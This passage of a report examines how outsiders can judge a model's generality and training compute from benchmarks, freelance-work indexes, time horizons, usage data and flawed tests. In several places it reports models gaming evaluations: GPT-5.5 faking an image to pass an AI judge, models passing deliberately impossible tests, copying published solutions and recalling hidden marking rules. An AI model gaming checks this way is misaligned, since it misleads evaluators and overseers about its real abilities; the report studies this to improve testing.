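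Most models also learn from much the same web text by similar methods, and some are modified copies of others. Ilić and Gignac reduced 3,862 models to 591 by removing near-duplicates, partly by comparing names, but models with different names may still share a parent. Ilić and Gignac avoided calling their factor artificial general intelligence, partly because high scores might reflect "achievement", meaning learned expertise, more than the ability to handle something new.

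Scores on different benchmarks also rise together because models improve over time. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 even between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, but warns that samples covering many years inflate such figures. A model from 2025 will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* removes the steady improvement over time and finds that all the correlations stay positive. Improvement over time therefore can't fully explain the correlations, but differences in spending still might, because at any given date some developers spend far more than others.

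The second component is weak evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's work on coding didn't make its models equally good at mathematics. ARC-AGI-3 may be stronger evidence. When its games came out, the leading models all scored close to zero, even though they were far ahead of earlier models on most other tests. The harness may partly explain the low scores.

The pattern across scores can predict results that nobody has measured yet, which is evidence for some real common ability. Ruan and colleagues used models weaker than GPT-4 to work out how scores on simple, ordinary benchmarks relate to success at agentic tasks. They then accurately predicted GPT-4's agentic score from its scores on those benchmarks. Such a prediction could also succeed without a common ability, as long as developers kept improving everything at similar rates.

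Even a very strong factor does not measure how general any one model is, because it describes differences within a group. If every model scored 90 per cent on every test, all of them would be broadly capable, but there would be no differences for a factor to explain. If their scores instead ranged from 2 to 8 per cent and rose together on every test, one factor would explain nearly all the differences, even though every model did badly on every test.

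The pattern may also not apply to a system outside the group. If an equation solver were added to the invented table and scored 95 in mathematics and 0 in law and coding, its average of 32 would put it between models A and B, making it look like a weak general model. Real data sets contain few such cases, because a program like AlphaGo, which played Go better than any person, can't take a law exam. The correlations come almost entirely from general-purpose language models, and an examiner can't assume that an unknown system is one of them.

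However, the examiner can check how well the system fits the pattern. A model that averages 32 should have three scores somewhere near 32, and the solver's scores are far from it. Inkling 2 Small had a similar mismatch between two real tests, doing well on the ARC grid puzzles and very badly on the games. A few varied tests can therefore show that a system is narrow when its average doesn't, provided that at least one of them is a test the developer didn't prepare for.

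### From scores back to training compute

If scores rise with training compute, it might be possible to read a model's compute off its scores. Ruan and colleagues found that this nearly works within a family, meaning models of different sizes that one developer built from the same recipe:

general score ≈ θ × log(training compute) + ν

The values of θ and ν differ by family. Within a family, compute explained more than 90 per cent of the variation in the general score. Someone who knew the compute of three Llama 2 models could estimate the compute of a fourth quite well from its general score.

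The method fails across model families because they can need different amounts of compute to reach the same score. One family might reach a score of 40 with 10²³ FLOP, while another with better training data reaches it with 10²². An outsider who sees only the score can't tell which side of the European Commission's threshold the model is on. Ruan and colleagues therefore convert scores into the compute a Llama 2 model would have needed to do as well. This figure is useful for comparing what models can do, but it doesn't show how much compute was used to train them.

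Better training methods widen the gap every year. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with plausible values from no change to fiftyfold. At the central rate, a model that needed 10²³ FLOP in 2023 would have needed about 3 × 10²¹ two years later. The plausible range over those two years runs from no change to a 2,500-fold drop, so even an outsider who knew exactly when a model was trained couldn't correct for its age with any precision.

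Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from this calculation, but a regulator can't ignore them. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model in the Commission-funded study almost matched LLaMA-3.1-405B, and nobody could have told from its score how little compute its own training had used.

A single benchmark is less informative still. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Epoch AI finds that most models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP do little better than guessing, so the test is no help in estimating compute around 10²³ FLOP. Above 10²⁴, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 percentage points, so a model that scores 12 points above the trend for its compute looks as if it used ten times as much. Denain (2025) adds in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that the trend omits many of the best models, such as OpenAI's o1, because there are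 no outside estimates of their compute.

### Estimating a model's size from outside

A model's size is easier to estimate than its training compute, because a model has to store what it knows in its parameters. Better methods can make reasoning more efficient, but a model can't deduce the year a minor university was founded, so it has to store that fact to know it. Earlier experiments suggest that a parameter holds roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge, so a founding year, which is about 9 bits, takes two to five parameters.

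In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) used this idea to write 1,400 factual questions, from famous facts to very obscure ones. Among 93 open models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by about 16 percentage points. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, which makes facts a steadier guide to size than reasoning tests. The 90 per cent margin of error is still about a factor of three in either direction. Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

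That estimate has already changed a lot from the 9.7 trillion in the paper's first version. In *Sanity-checking “Incompressible Knowledge Probes”*, two critics, Benjamin and Lawrence, reran the analysis with two corrections and got about 1.5 trillion. Li had deducted points for wrong answers, but the code raised negative scores to zero. This raised the scores of small models, which guess a lot, and so made large ones look bigger than they were. The critics also removed 131 questions that were ambiguous or had wrong answers. One asked which country Cape Simpson is in, with "Greenland" as the accepted answer, although Alaska and Antarctica each have a Cape Simpson too. Li has since stopped deducting points and dropped 89 questions. The critics think the basic idea is sound, but they warn that their own figure shows how fragile the method is and shouldn't be taken as the model's true size.

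A model that often declines to answer also looks smaller than it is. With extended reasoning turned off, Li's estimates for Claude Opus fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes the drop to the later version's more frequent refusals.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates models' sizes from how well they predict the next word in famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*, which are in nearly every developer's training data. For 19 dense models, each estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. Many large models are instead "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. For 16 of those, the method gave only a minimum size, between 11 and 86 per cent of the true size.

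The method also works only on general-purpose models, because heavy training for one speciality can make a large model forget texts such as Lewis Carroll's. An examiner would therefore need to know that a model was general-purpose before using the method. A developer could also defeat the method by training a model to forget these texts.

Price and speed also give clues to a model's size, because larger models need more hardware to produce each token and so tend to be slower and cost more to run. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) analyzes this relationship in detail. Erdil's earlier article, *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024), used price and speed to estimate that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters. But a company can charge far more than a model costs to run, so *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing*, from the Machine Intelligence Research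 Institute, treats price as giving only a maximum size, assuming that the company isn't selling at a loss.

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, and the outside estimates are far apart.

| Evidence | Estimate for GPT-4o (parameters) |
|---|---|
| Famous texts (Nikolić) | at least 111 billion |
| Price and speed (Erdil) | about 200 billion, possibly off by a factor of two |
| Obscure facts (Li, first version) | 720 billion |
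| Price alone (MIRI) | at most 2 trillion |

These figures don't strictly contradict one another, since two of them are limits, but together they allow anything from 111 billion to 2 trillion.

### Why size doesn't give compute

Training compute depends on both parameters and training tokens, but all these methods estimate only the parameters. Erdil points out that developers can increase compute without making a model larger, as Meta did between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B. Both models have 70 billion parameters, but Meta trained the first on about 2 trillion tokens and the second on about 15 trillion. The usual formula gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP for the first and 6.3 × 10²⁴ for the second.

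A model's scores don't clearly reflect how many tokens it was trained on either. Burnell and colleagues found practically no correlation between the number of training tokens and any of their three factors. This is weak evidence, because they had token counts for only some of the models and most of those counts were similar. But no method seems to estimate training tokens from a model's answers as well as existing methods estimate its size.

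For a mixture-of-experts model, even an exact count of total parameters can give the wrong training compute. The formula uses only the parameters active for each token, but Li found that a model's factual knowledge follows its total parameters more closely than its active ones. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B has 397 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token, so putting the total into the formula would overstate its training compute by a factor of about 23.

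These uncertainties multiply. Using Li's range for GPT-5.5, the model's training compute could be anywhere from 4.5 × 10²⁴ to 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP if it uses between 5 and 100 per cent of its parameters for each token and OpenAI trained it on between 10 and 40 trillion tokens. That range runs from under half of the EU's threshold for systemic risk to more than 300 times the threshold.

An estimate of size can still settle some easy cases. A dense model with 100 billion parameters passes the 10²³ FLOP threshold after only 167 billion training tokens. Developers now use many times that number, so an outsider could safely assume the model is above the threshold. A model with 3 billion parameters passes it only after about 5.6 trillion tokens. Some developers train small models on more than that and others on less, so an outsider can't tell from size alone whether such a model is above the threshold.

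## Evidence from real work and discoveries

Most tests of AI use tasks written for the test. An examiner can instead look at work that people are already paid to do, as Nilsson proposed with his employment test, or at previously unsolved problems. Paid work is a better guide to usefulness than an exam question, and a model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody had solved.

### Freelance projects

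Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* to test whether AI agents can complete past freelance jobs well enough for a client to accept the results. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers through Upwork, a website where companies hire people for remote work, and bought samples of their past projects. These freelancers supplied most of the final 240 projects. Each project includes a brief, any files the freelancer needed, and the freelancer's finished work. One brief asks for five short 3D animations of a pair of earbuds, and another for a web game in which falling objects merge. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

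Evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. Each project gets up to three evaluations, and the majority decides. The researchers had first tried detailed checklists but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because nearly all the work failed and two people who each rejected 97 per cent of projects at random would agree about as often. The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They reviewed every pass, and when they judged 50 random projects again, they found none that the evaluators had wrongly rejected.

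| Published | Agent | Projects completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3 |

The November figures come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The last figure is based on only 240 projects, so its margin of error is about six percentage points either way.

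In 2025 many agents failed in basic ways, such as submitting corrupt files or an 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes. Manus completed projects worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 per cent, and mostly succeeded at the cheaper ones.

Part of the later rise comes from better working conditions. An attempt cost $2.34 on average in 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 agents had up to 24 hours per project, a budget of $50 (or $150 for Fable 5), more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised their drafts. Better conditions are less likely to explain the gap between Fable 5.2 and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which completed 17.9 per cent in Anthropic's comparison.

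The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to match human decisions on older models, but the judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's work, while people had passed only 6.25 per cent. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of a bathroom, but its 3D file contained a crude, untextured model. For now, a regulator that wants this kind of evidence has to pay people to examine the work.

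### How much of human work the index covers

The 240 projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires physical labour, a team or conversation with the client, and work whose value takes time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. These exclusions probably make the index easier than remote work as a whole. But the researchers also left out most kinds of writing, partly because AI could already do many of those jobs, and that makes the index harder.

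A score of 41.3 per cent doesn't mean that Fable 5.2 could do 41.3 per cent of jobs, or even of remote jobs. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that only 37 per cent of US jobs could be done entirely from home, and freelance projects are a small and unusual part of that work.

A low score is not evidence that a model lacks generality. GPT-5 completed 1.7 per cent of the projects in 2025, although it was clearly a general-purpose model. Its score was low because the index requires professional quality, which is a higher standard than the competence required by the EU AI Act. A high score is more informative, since no narrow program could do well on all of animation, floor plans, data analysis and web games. A specialist program could still complete a few projects. For example, agents did well in 2025 at separating a singer's voice from the backing music, which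 ordinary audio software can also do. A regulator would learn more from the number of categories in which a model succeeds than from its overall completion rate.

### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. Its measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

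chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person needs, and models usually finish several times faster.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the measure in March 2025 and put the best model at about 50 minutes. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks by November 2026. That is about five doublings in 20 months. METR needed the new tasks because its old ones were too short to measure the best models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the version of the old set that METR (2026) released in January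 took people eight hours or more, and by May METR was warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable.

The horizon is much shorter if the model has to be reliable. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes for success half the time but only 25 minutes for success 80 per cent of the time, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Fitting the curve to those two points gives a b of about 0.8 and horizons of less than four minutes for 95 per cent reliability and about half a minute for 99 per cent. Both of these horizons are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one.

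A success rate of one half can also be an average of tasks the model always completes and tasks it always fails. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A customer who knows which tasks are in the first group can rely on the model for them more than the average suggests.

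The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the rate of doubling barely changed under different assumptions, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, the 27-hour figure could be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62.

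### Why a time horizon doesn't measure breadth

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark the answers. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other activities, including self-driving and operating a computer. It found that horizons grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length. METR expects horizons across all paid work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

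The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects in the Remote Labor Index by how long they had taken the professionals who did them, and models did no worse on the long ones. The models still couldn't do some things that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. Within programming, human time is a reasonable guide to how hard a task is for models, but it isn't across different kinds of work.

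A model that could only write software might therefore have a 27-hour horizon and still be narrow, because the horizon measures how much a model can do within one field. To use horizons as evidence of generality, an examiner would need a separate one for each of many fields, and the method may not apply in some fields.

### Work that a program can't mark

METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff to use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an article in *MIT Technology Review*, says that the staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

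Epoch AI tested AI models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the successors to those two, and found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

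Data from inside the AI companies support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style estimates of time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. For 80 per cent reliability, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison is rough, because Naam extrapolated the benchmark figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index, and employees may give an AI some tasks that nobody could complete. Even if the true ratio were only ten, a horizon measured on tidy programming tasks would be a poor guide to what a model can do in an office.

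Meeting two thirds of the requirements on jobs as different as graphic design and research planning is a sign of breadth, so these results don't make the models less general-purpose. But they do count against the claim that the models can do whatever people can, as most definitions of AGI require.

### Controlling a robot

Programming, contracts and reports all consist of text. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested several language models on something further from their usual work, controlling a simulated humanoid robot. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks.

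This looks like transfer, which means using what was learned in one area to do something in another. A model that has read about cups and seen pictures of them may know enough about objects and space to help it move a robot's arm. But as with the ARC-AGI-3 games, outsiders don't know whether OpenAI trained the model on similar tasks, so they can't tell how much of the result is transfer. On RoboDojo Sim, another simulated robotics test, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored 27.6 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent. The increase could come from general improvement or from training on similar tasks.

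Uncertainty about a model's training matters much more for general intelligence than for general-purpose AI. A model that can draft a lease and steer a robot has a wide range of abilities even if someone trained it to do both. But to show that it can learn new things as people do, an examiner would have to know that the robot was unfamiliar to it. Success in a simulation also falls well short of Wozniak's test, which requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

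### What a discovery shows

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which asks whether the standard equations for flowing fluids always have well-behaved solutions in three dimensions. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. According to OpenAI, an internal model produced the proof, and a second model, GPT-6 Astra, formalized and verified it. AGI Society noted that month that the proof was still open to independent scrutiny.

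A proof like this has two advantages as evidence. The answer couldn't have been in the training data, because nobody had it. Other mathematicians can also check a formal proof with software, so they don't have to trust the company that it is correct. They still have to trust the company about how the model found the proof, including how much people helped and how many attempts failed.

But a discovery alone is very weak evidence of breadth. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. EQP could do nothing but rewrite equations. The OpenAI model is surely far broader, but the evidence for its breadth has to come from outside the proof.

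Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI. A computer can check each attempted proof, so models can practise on huge numbers of problems, as with ARC's grid puzzles. When Epoch AI looked for signs that AI progress had sped up, it found them mainly in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. It warned that progress on harder-to-check work might not have sped up in the same way. The office tests suggest that it hasn't, or at least that AI started from much further behind on such work.

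A discovery by a public model is more useful to an examiner than one by an internal model, because the examiner can test what else the public model can do. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2, a public model, solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Anyone with an account can also ask it to draft a lease or fix a spreadsheet. Outsiders can't test OpenAI's internal model this way and have only its proof to examine.

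### Which model did it

Results from several AI systems, taken together, aren't evidence of what any one of them can do. News about AI in 2026 included a famous proof, a robot and a large share of freelance projects, but these were the work of different models. An internal model produced the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, GPT-6.2 Astra got the best score with the robot, and Claude Fable 5.2 did best at the freelance work. AGI Society makes the same point about GPT-6 Astra, which helped only with checking the proof.

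Leading models have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scores a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Combining the best scores from different models would therefore describe a model that looks more general than any real one.

An examiner should therefore make a separate list for each model. These are some of the percentage scores that Anthropic published for two models in November 2026:

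| Kind of task (benchmark) | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 41.3 | 20.8 |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 51.4 | 41.4 |
| Programming (FrontierCode 2.0) | 49.1 | 42.8 |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.1) | 89.3 | 79.5 |
| Hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 74.2 | 57.2 |
| Reading charts (Chartography) | 73.4 | 71.0 |
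| Simulated robotics (RoboDojo Sim) | 64.9 | 29.8 |

Anthropic chose the benchmarks and ran the robotics test itself, which is reason for some caution about its lead over a competitor. But the range of tasks matters more than the lead for judging generality. Either column shows what a single model can do, so it is better evidence than a longer list of feats by several models.

One product name can also cover more than one model. For safety reasons, Fable 5.2 automatically passes many questions about cybersecurity and biology to older, less capable Opus models, so someone who tests it on biology through an ordinary account may be testing Opus 5. Anthropic's published results for protein design, by contrast, come from Mythos 5.2, a version with fewer safeguards that only approved organisations can use.

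The number of models behind a product matters in law, because the EU AI Act's duties attach to models, though it may not matter to customers. It also matters when judging general intelligence. A company could connect a thousand specialist models through a program that sends each request to the right one, and the product would seem very general until somebody gave it a task that none of the specialists could do.

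### What people use a model for

Once a model is on sale, customers use it for a far wider range of tasks than any examiner could test. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa et al., Anthropic, 2025) matched more than four million conversations with Claude to the tasks in the US government's database of occupations. Programming and writing made up nearly half of the use, but in about 36 per cent of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the job's tasks.

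*How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Chatterji and colleagues, found a different mix. Nearly 80 per cent of conversations were requests for practical advice, information or help with writing. Programming was a small share, and most use was unrelated to work. The two studies sorted conversations differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but both show that people use the same product for many unrelated tasks.

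Offices now use AI for much more than conversation. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Anthropic was also writing more code per person, closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts. However, it is an unusual company, with a strong incentive to use its own product and to say that it works.

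Use is weaker evidence of ability than a graded test, because people often ask a model for things it does badly. Repeated use is better evidence, since customers tend to stop paying for something that doesn't work. El-Mhamdi and colleagues objected that any count of distinct tasks depends on how finely someone divides them. A popular model will also show more kinds of use than an equally capable one that few people have heard of.

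Still, a regulator can observe how a model is used without the developer's help. The developer and perhaps the company that rented out the chips know the training compute, whereas thousands of customers know how they use the model. The regulator could survey a random sample of them, asking which tasks they have given the model more than once and whether they had to redo the work. It could also read job advertisements and public contracts. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that clients were asking for AI in more kinds of freelance work, and much of that information is in the advertisements.

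It is also hard for a provider to make a model look less capable in usage data, because hiding abilities from customers means losing the income from them. The method's main limitation is that it only works once a model has been on sale for a while. It would have provided no evidence about the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes proof, and it would not help a monitor find a model that a government was keeping secret.

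## Why a test result can mislead

Before a model goes on sale, there are no customers to survey, so an examiner has to rely on tests. Passing a test is stronger evidence that a model has an ability than failing is that it lacks one. If a model translates a contract correctly, it can translate contracts of that kind, at least with the prompt and software the examiner used. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but the examiner may also have worded the request badly, chosen unsuitable software or stopped the model too soon. An examiner with only black-box access may be unable to tell these causes apart.

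A pass can mislead too, because the model may have seen the answer in training or found a way to pass the marking program's checks without doing the task. Researchers have measured both kinds of error by experimenting on the tests.

### How far test conditions change a score

Elicitation is the effort an examiner makes to get a model's best performance. It can affect a test score more than the choice of model does. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

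*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), examines how computation affects test results. The researchers gave six models from 2025 and early 2026 many more tokens than usual and let them submit up to 999 answers in each attempt.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
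|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems. Still, the table shows that an examiner can't predict whether more computation would have turned a failure into a pass. HealthBench scores hardly changed when the computation limit rose 600-fold. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while newer ones mostly kept gaining, so a limit that was fair in 2025 may understate a later model's ability.

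Some of the gain comes from repeated guessing. The study counts a problem as solved if any submitted answer was right, but a customer who doesn't know the answer can't tell which one is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the researchers told the models whether each answer was correct and 8.3 points when they didn't.

A model's score can depend on its harness, the software that runs it and gives it tools. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) kept the questions the same and changed the harness. GAIA's questions require an AI assistant to search the web and read files. One harness let the model alternate between thinking and using tools, another made it write a plan first, and another split the work between a planner, a worker and a checker. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst scores were 28 points apart, or 14 if runs that hit a software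 fault count as failures. GPT-5.5's were 6 points apart. The simplest harness also had a different web tool, which may explain part of the gap.

Among Anthropic's models, the strongest gained the most from structured harnesses on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. An examiner who uses the same simple harness for every company's models may therefore put some companies at a disadvantage.

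The wording of a prompt can matter just as much for small models. *DRInQ* (2026) tests whether models understand what people imply in conversation. Better prompts raised GPT-5-nano's accuracy from 41 to 73 per cent and GPT-5-mini's from 71 to 81, but did little for larger models. A more elaborate prompt can also lower scores. *Caliper* (2026) gave smaller models a four-step prompt that earlier researchers had developed for GPT-4, and between 15 and 70 per cent of the models' answers had no readable yes or no. Average accuracy fell to 31 per cent, well below chance, because the models had failed to follow the format.

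Small models are the most likely to score near a pass mark for general-purpose AI. With a pass mark of 60 per cent on *DRInQ*, GPT-5-nano would pass or fail depending on the prompt. Burden and colleagues propose fixing the test conditions in advance, which makes results comparable but can't ensure that the conditions suit every model. A failure is stronger evidence if the examiner has tried several prompts and harnesses and raised the token limit until the score stopped rising.

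### Faulty marking

A test can mark a correct answer as wrong. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs and requested changes from open-source software projects. The model proposes a change to the code, which counts as correct if it passes tests that the model can't see. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. One hidden test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the instructions, so a correct solution that gave the function another name would fail.

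OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the replacement's tasks are broken too. Some reject correct solutions and others accept incomplete ones. The best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If only 70 per cent of the tasks are sound, at least 10 percentage points of the leading model's score must come from broken tasks.

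Stricter marking can change both scores and rankings. *SWE-ABS* (2026) added harder checks to about half of SWE-bench Verified's tasks. The five leading agents lost an average of 14.6 points, and all of the top 30 changed rank. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), people who maintain software projects like those in the benchmark would have rejected many of the changes that passed automatic marking. METR adds that this isn't necessarily a fundamental limit, because the agents might do better with feedback.

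Models can also exploit the marking. *ImpossibleBench* changes programming tests so that they contradict the instructions, so an honest model can't pass. Five models from 2025 still passed between 39 and 76 per cent of the time. A model with access to the internet or a project's full history may also find the published solution. Cursor, which makes AI coding software, describes this risk in a study. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from project histories. An examiner can catch much of this by reading what the model did during the test, but only if the provider shows those steps.

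### Remembered answers

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about SWE-bench Verified, and all three could reproduce parts of the original solutions or the exact wording of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash could do so when given only a task's identification number.

Memory can also let a model pass a flawed test that an equally capable model would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the instructions didn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning shows it remembered the setting from a later version of the software.

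*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for contamination in four open base models, which are models not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test, in order and with their answers. It reproduced 96 per cent of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including a misspelling of "example". It also reproduced 80 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems.

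When the researchers marked every reproduced question wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, dropping it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. This method overcorrects, since ERNIE might have solved many of those questions without having seen them. Contamination could therefore have added anywhere from 0 to 16.6 points to its average.

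An outsider can't use this method on most commercial chatbots, because it requires a base model and control over when the model stops writing. Searching the web for the test questions is easier. *BenchMarker* (2026) combined Google searches with GPT-5, and 86 per cent of the multiple-choice questions it flagged as contaminated were, but it missed many other contaminated questions. Models tended to score higher on the contaminated questions. But a question's presence on the web doesn't prove that a particular developer trained a model on it.

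Developers can't prevent contamination just by deleting exact copies of the test from the training data. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, online discussions and text from other models may still contain the answers. A distilled model could pick up its parent model's contamination this way even if its own developer never saw the test.

According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), easy questions are more likely than hard ones to appear in training data, because hard questions, which specialists write under controlled conditions, spread less widely. This makes general-purpose AI harder to identify, since a sensible pass mark for competence depends on fairly easy questions, the part of a public benchmark that models are most likely to have memorised.

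### How long a new test stays useful

A developer can also prepare a model for a benchmark by training it on questions similar to the benchmark's, as may have happened with ARC's grid puzzles. Researchers check for this by changing the test slightly and seeing whether the score falls.

DeepSWE is a good example because its 113 programming tasks were new. The company Datacurve wrote them from scratch and, as Epoch AI explains, never added the solutions to the public projects they concern. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, dates the first version to 1 June 2026. By November, another group had changed either the requirements or the starting code in 89 of the tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested two models on both versions. On the altered version, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent, and the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot,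 fell from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent.

Within six months, these models did 13 to 16 points better on the published tasks than on close variants. Some of the gap may be because the altered tasks are harder. An examiner could check by giving both versions to a model whose training ended before June. If that model's score fell just as far, familiarity with the published tasks would not explain the gap. Both models still passed more than 60 per cent of the altered tasks, so preparation explains only part of their success.

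The same researchers found signs that Kimi K3.1 Pro had seen hidden marking rules for another benchmark. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When they asked the model to list its instructions, it included the range that the hidden test checks for each of the four voices, although the task doesn't mention these ranges. A musician might guess them, so this example alone proves little. It is more convincing that the model listed at least one hidden rule for 34 of 66 tasks, while the previous version, Kimi K3, did so for 6.

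Secret questions help because a developer can't train on something it has never seen. But when an examiner sends a question to a model on the developer's servers, the developer receives a copy. It may promise not to train on customers' messages, but the examiner can't verify this, so a question is reliably secret only the first time it is used.

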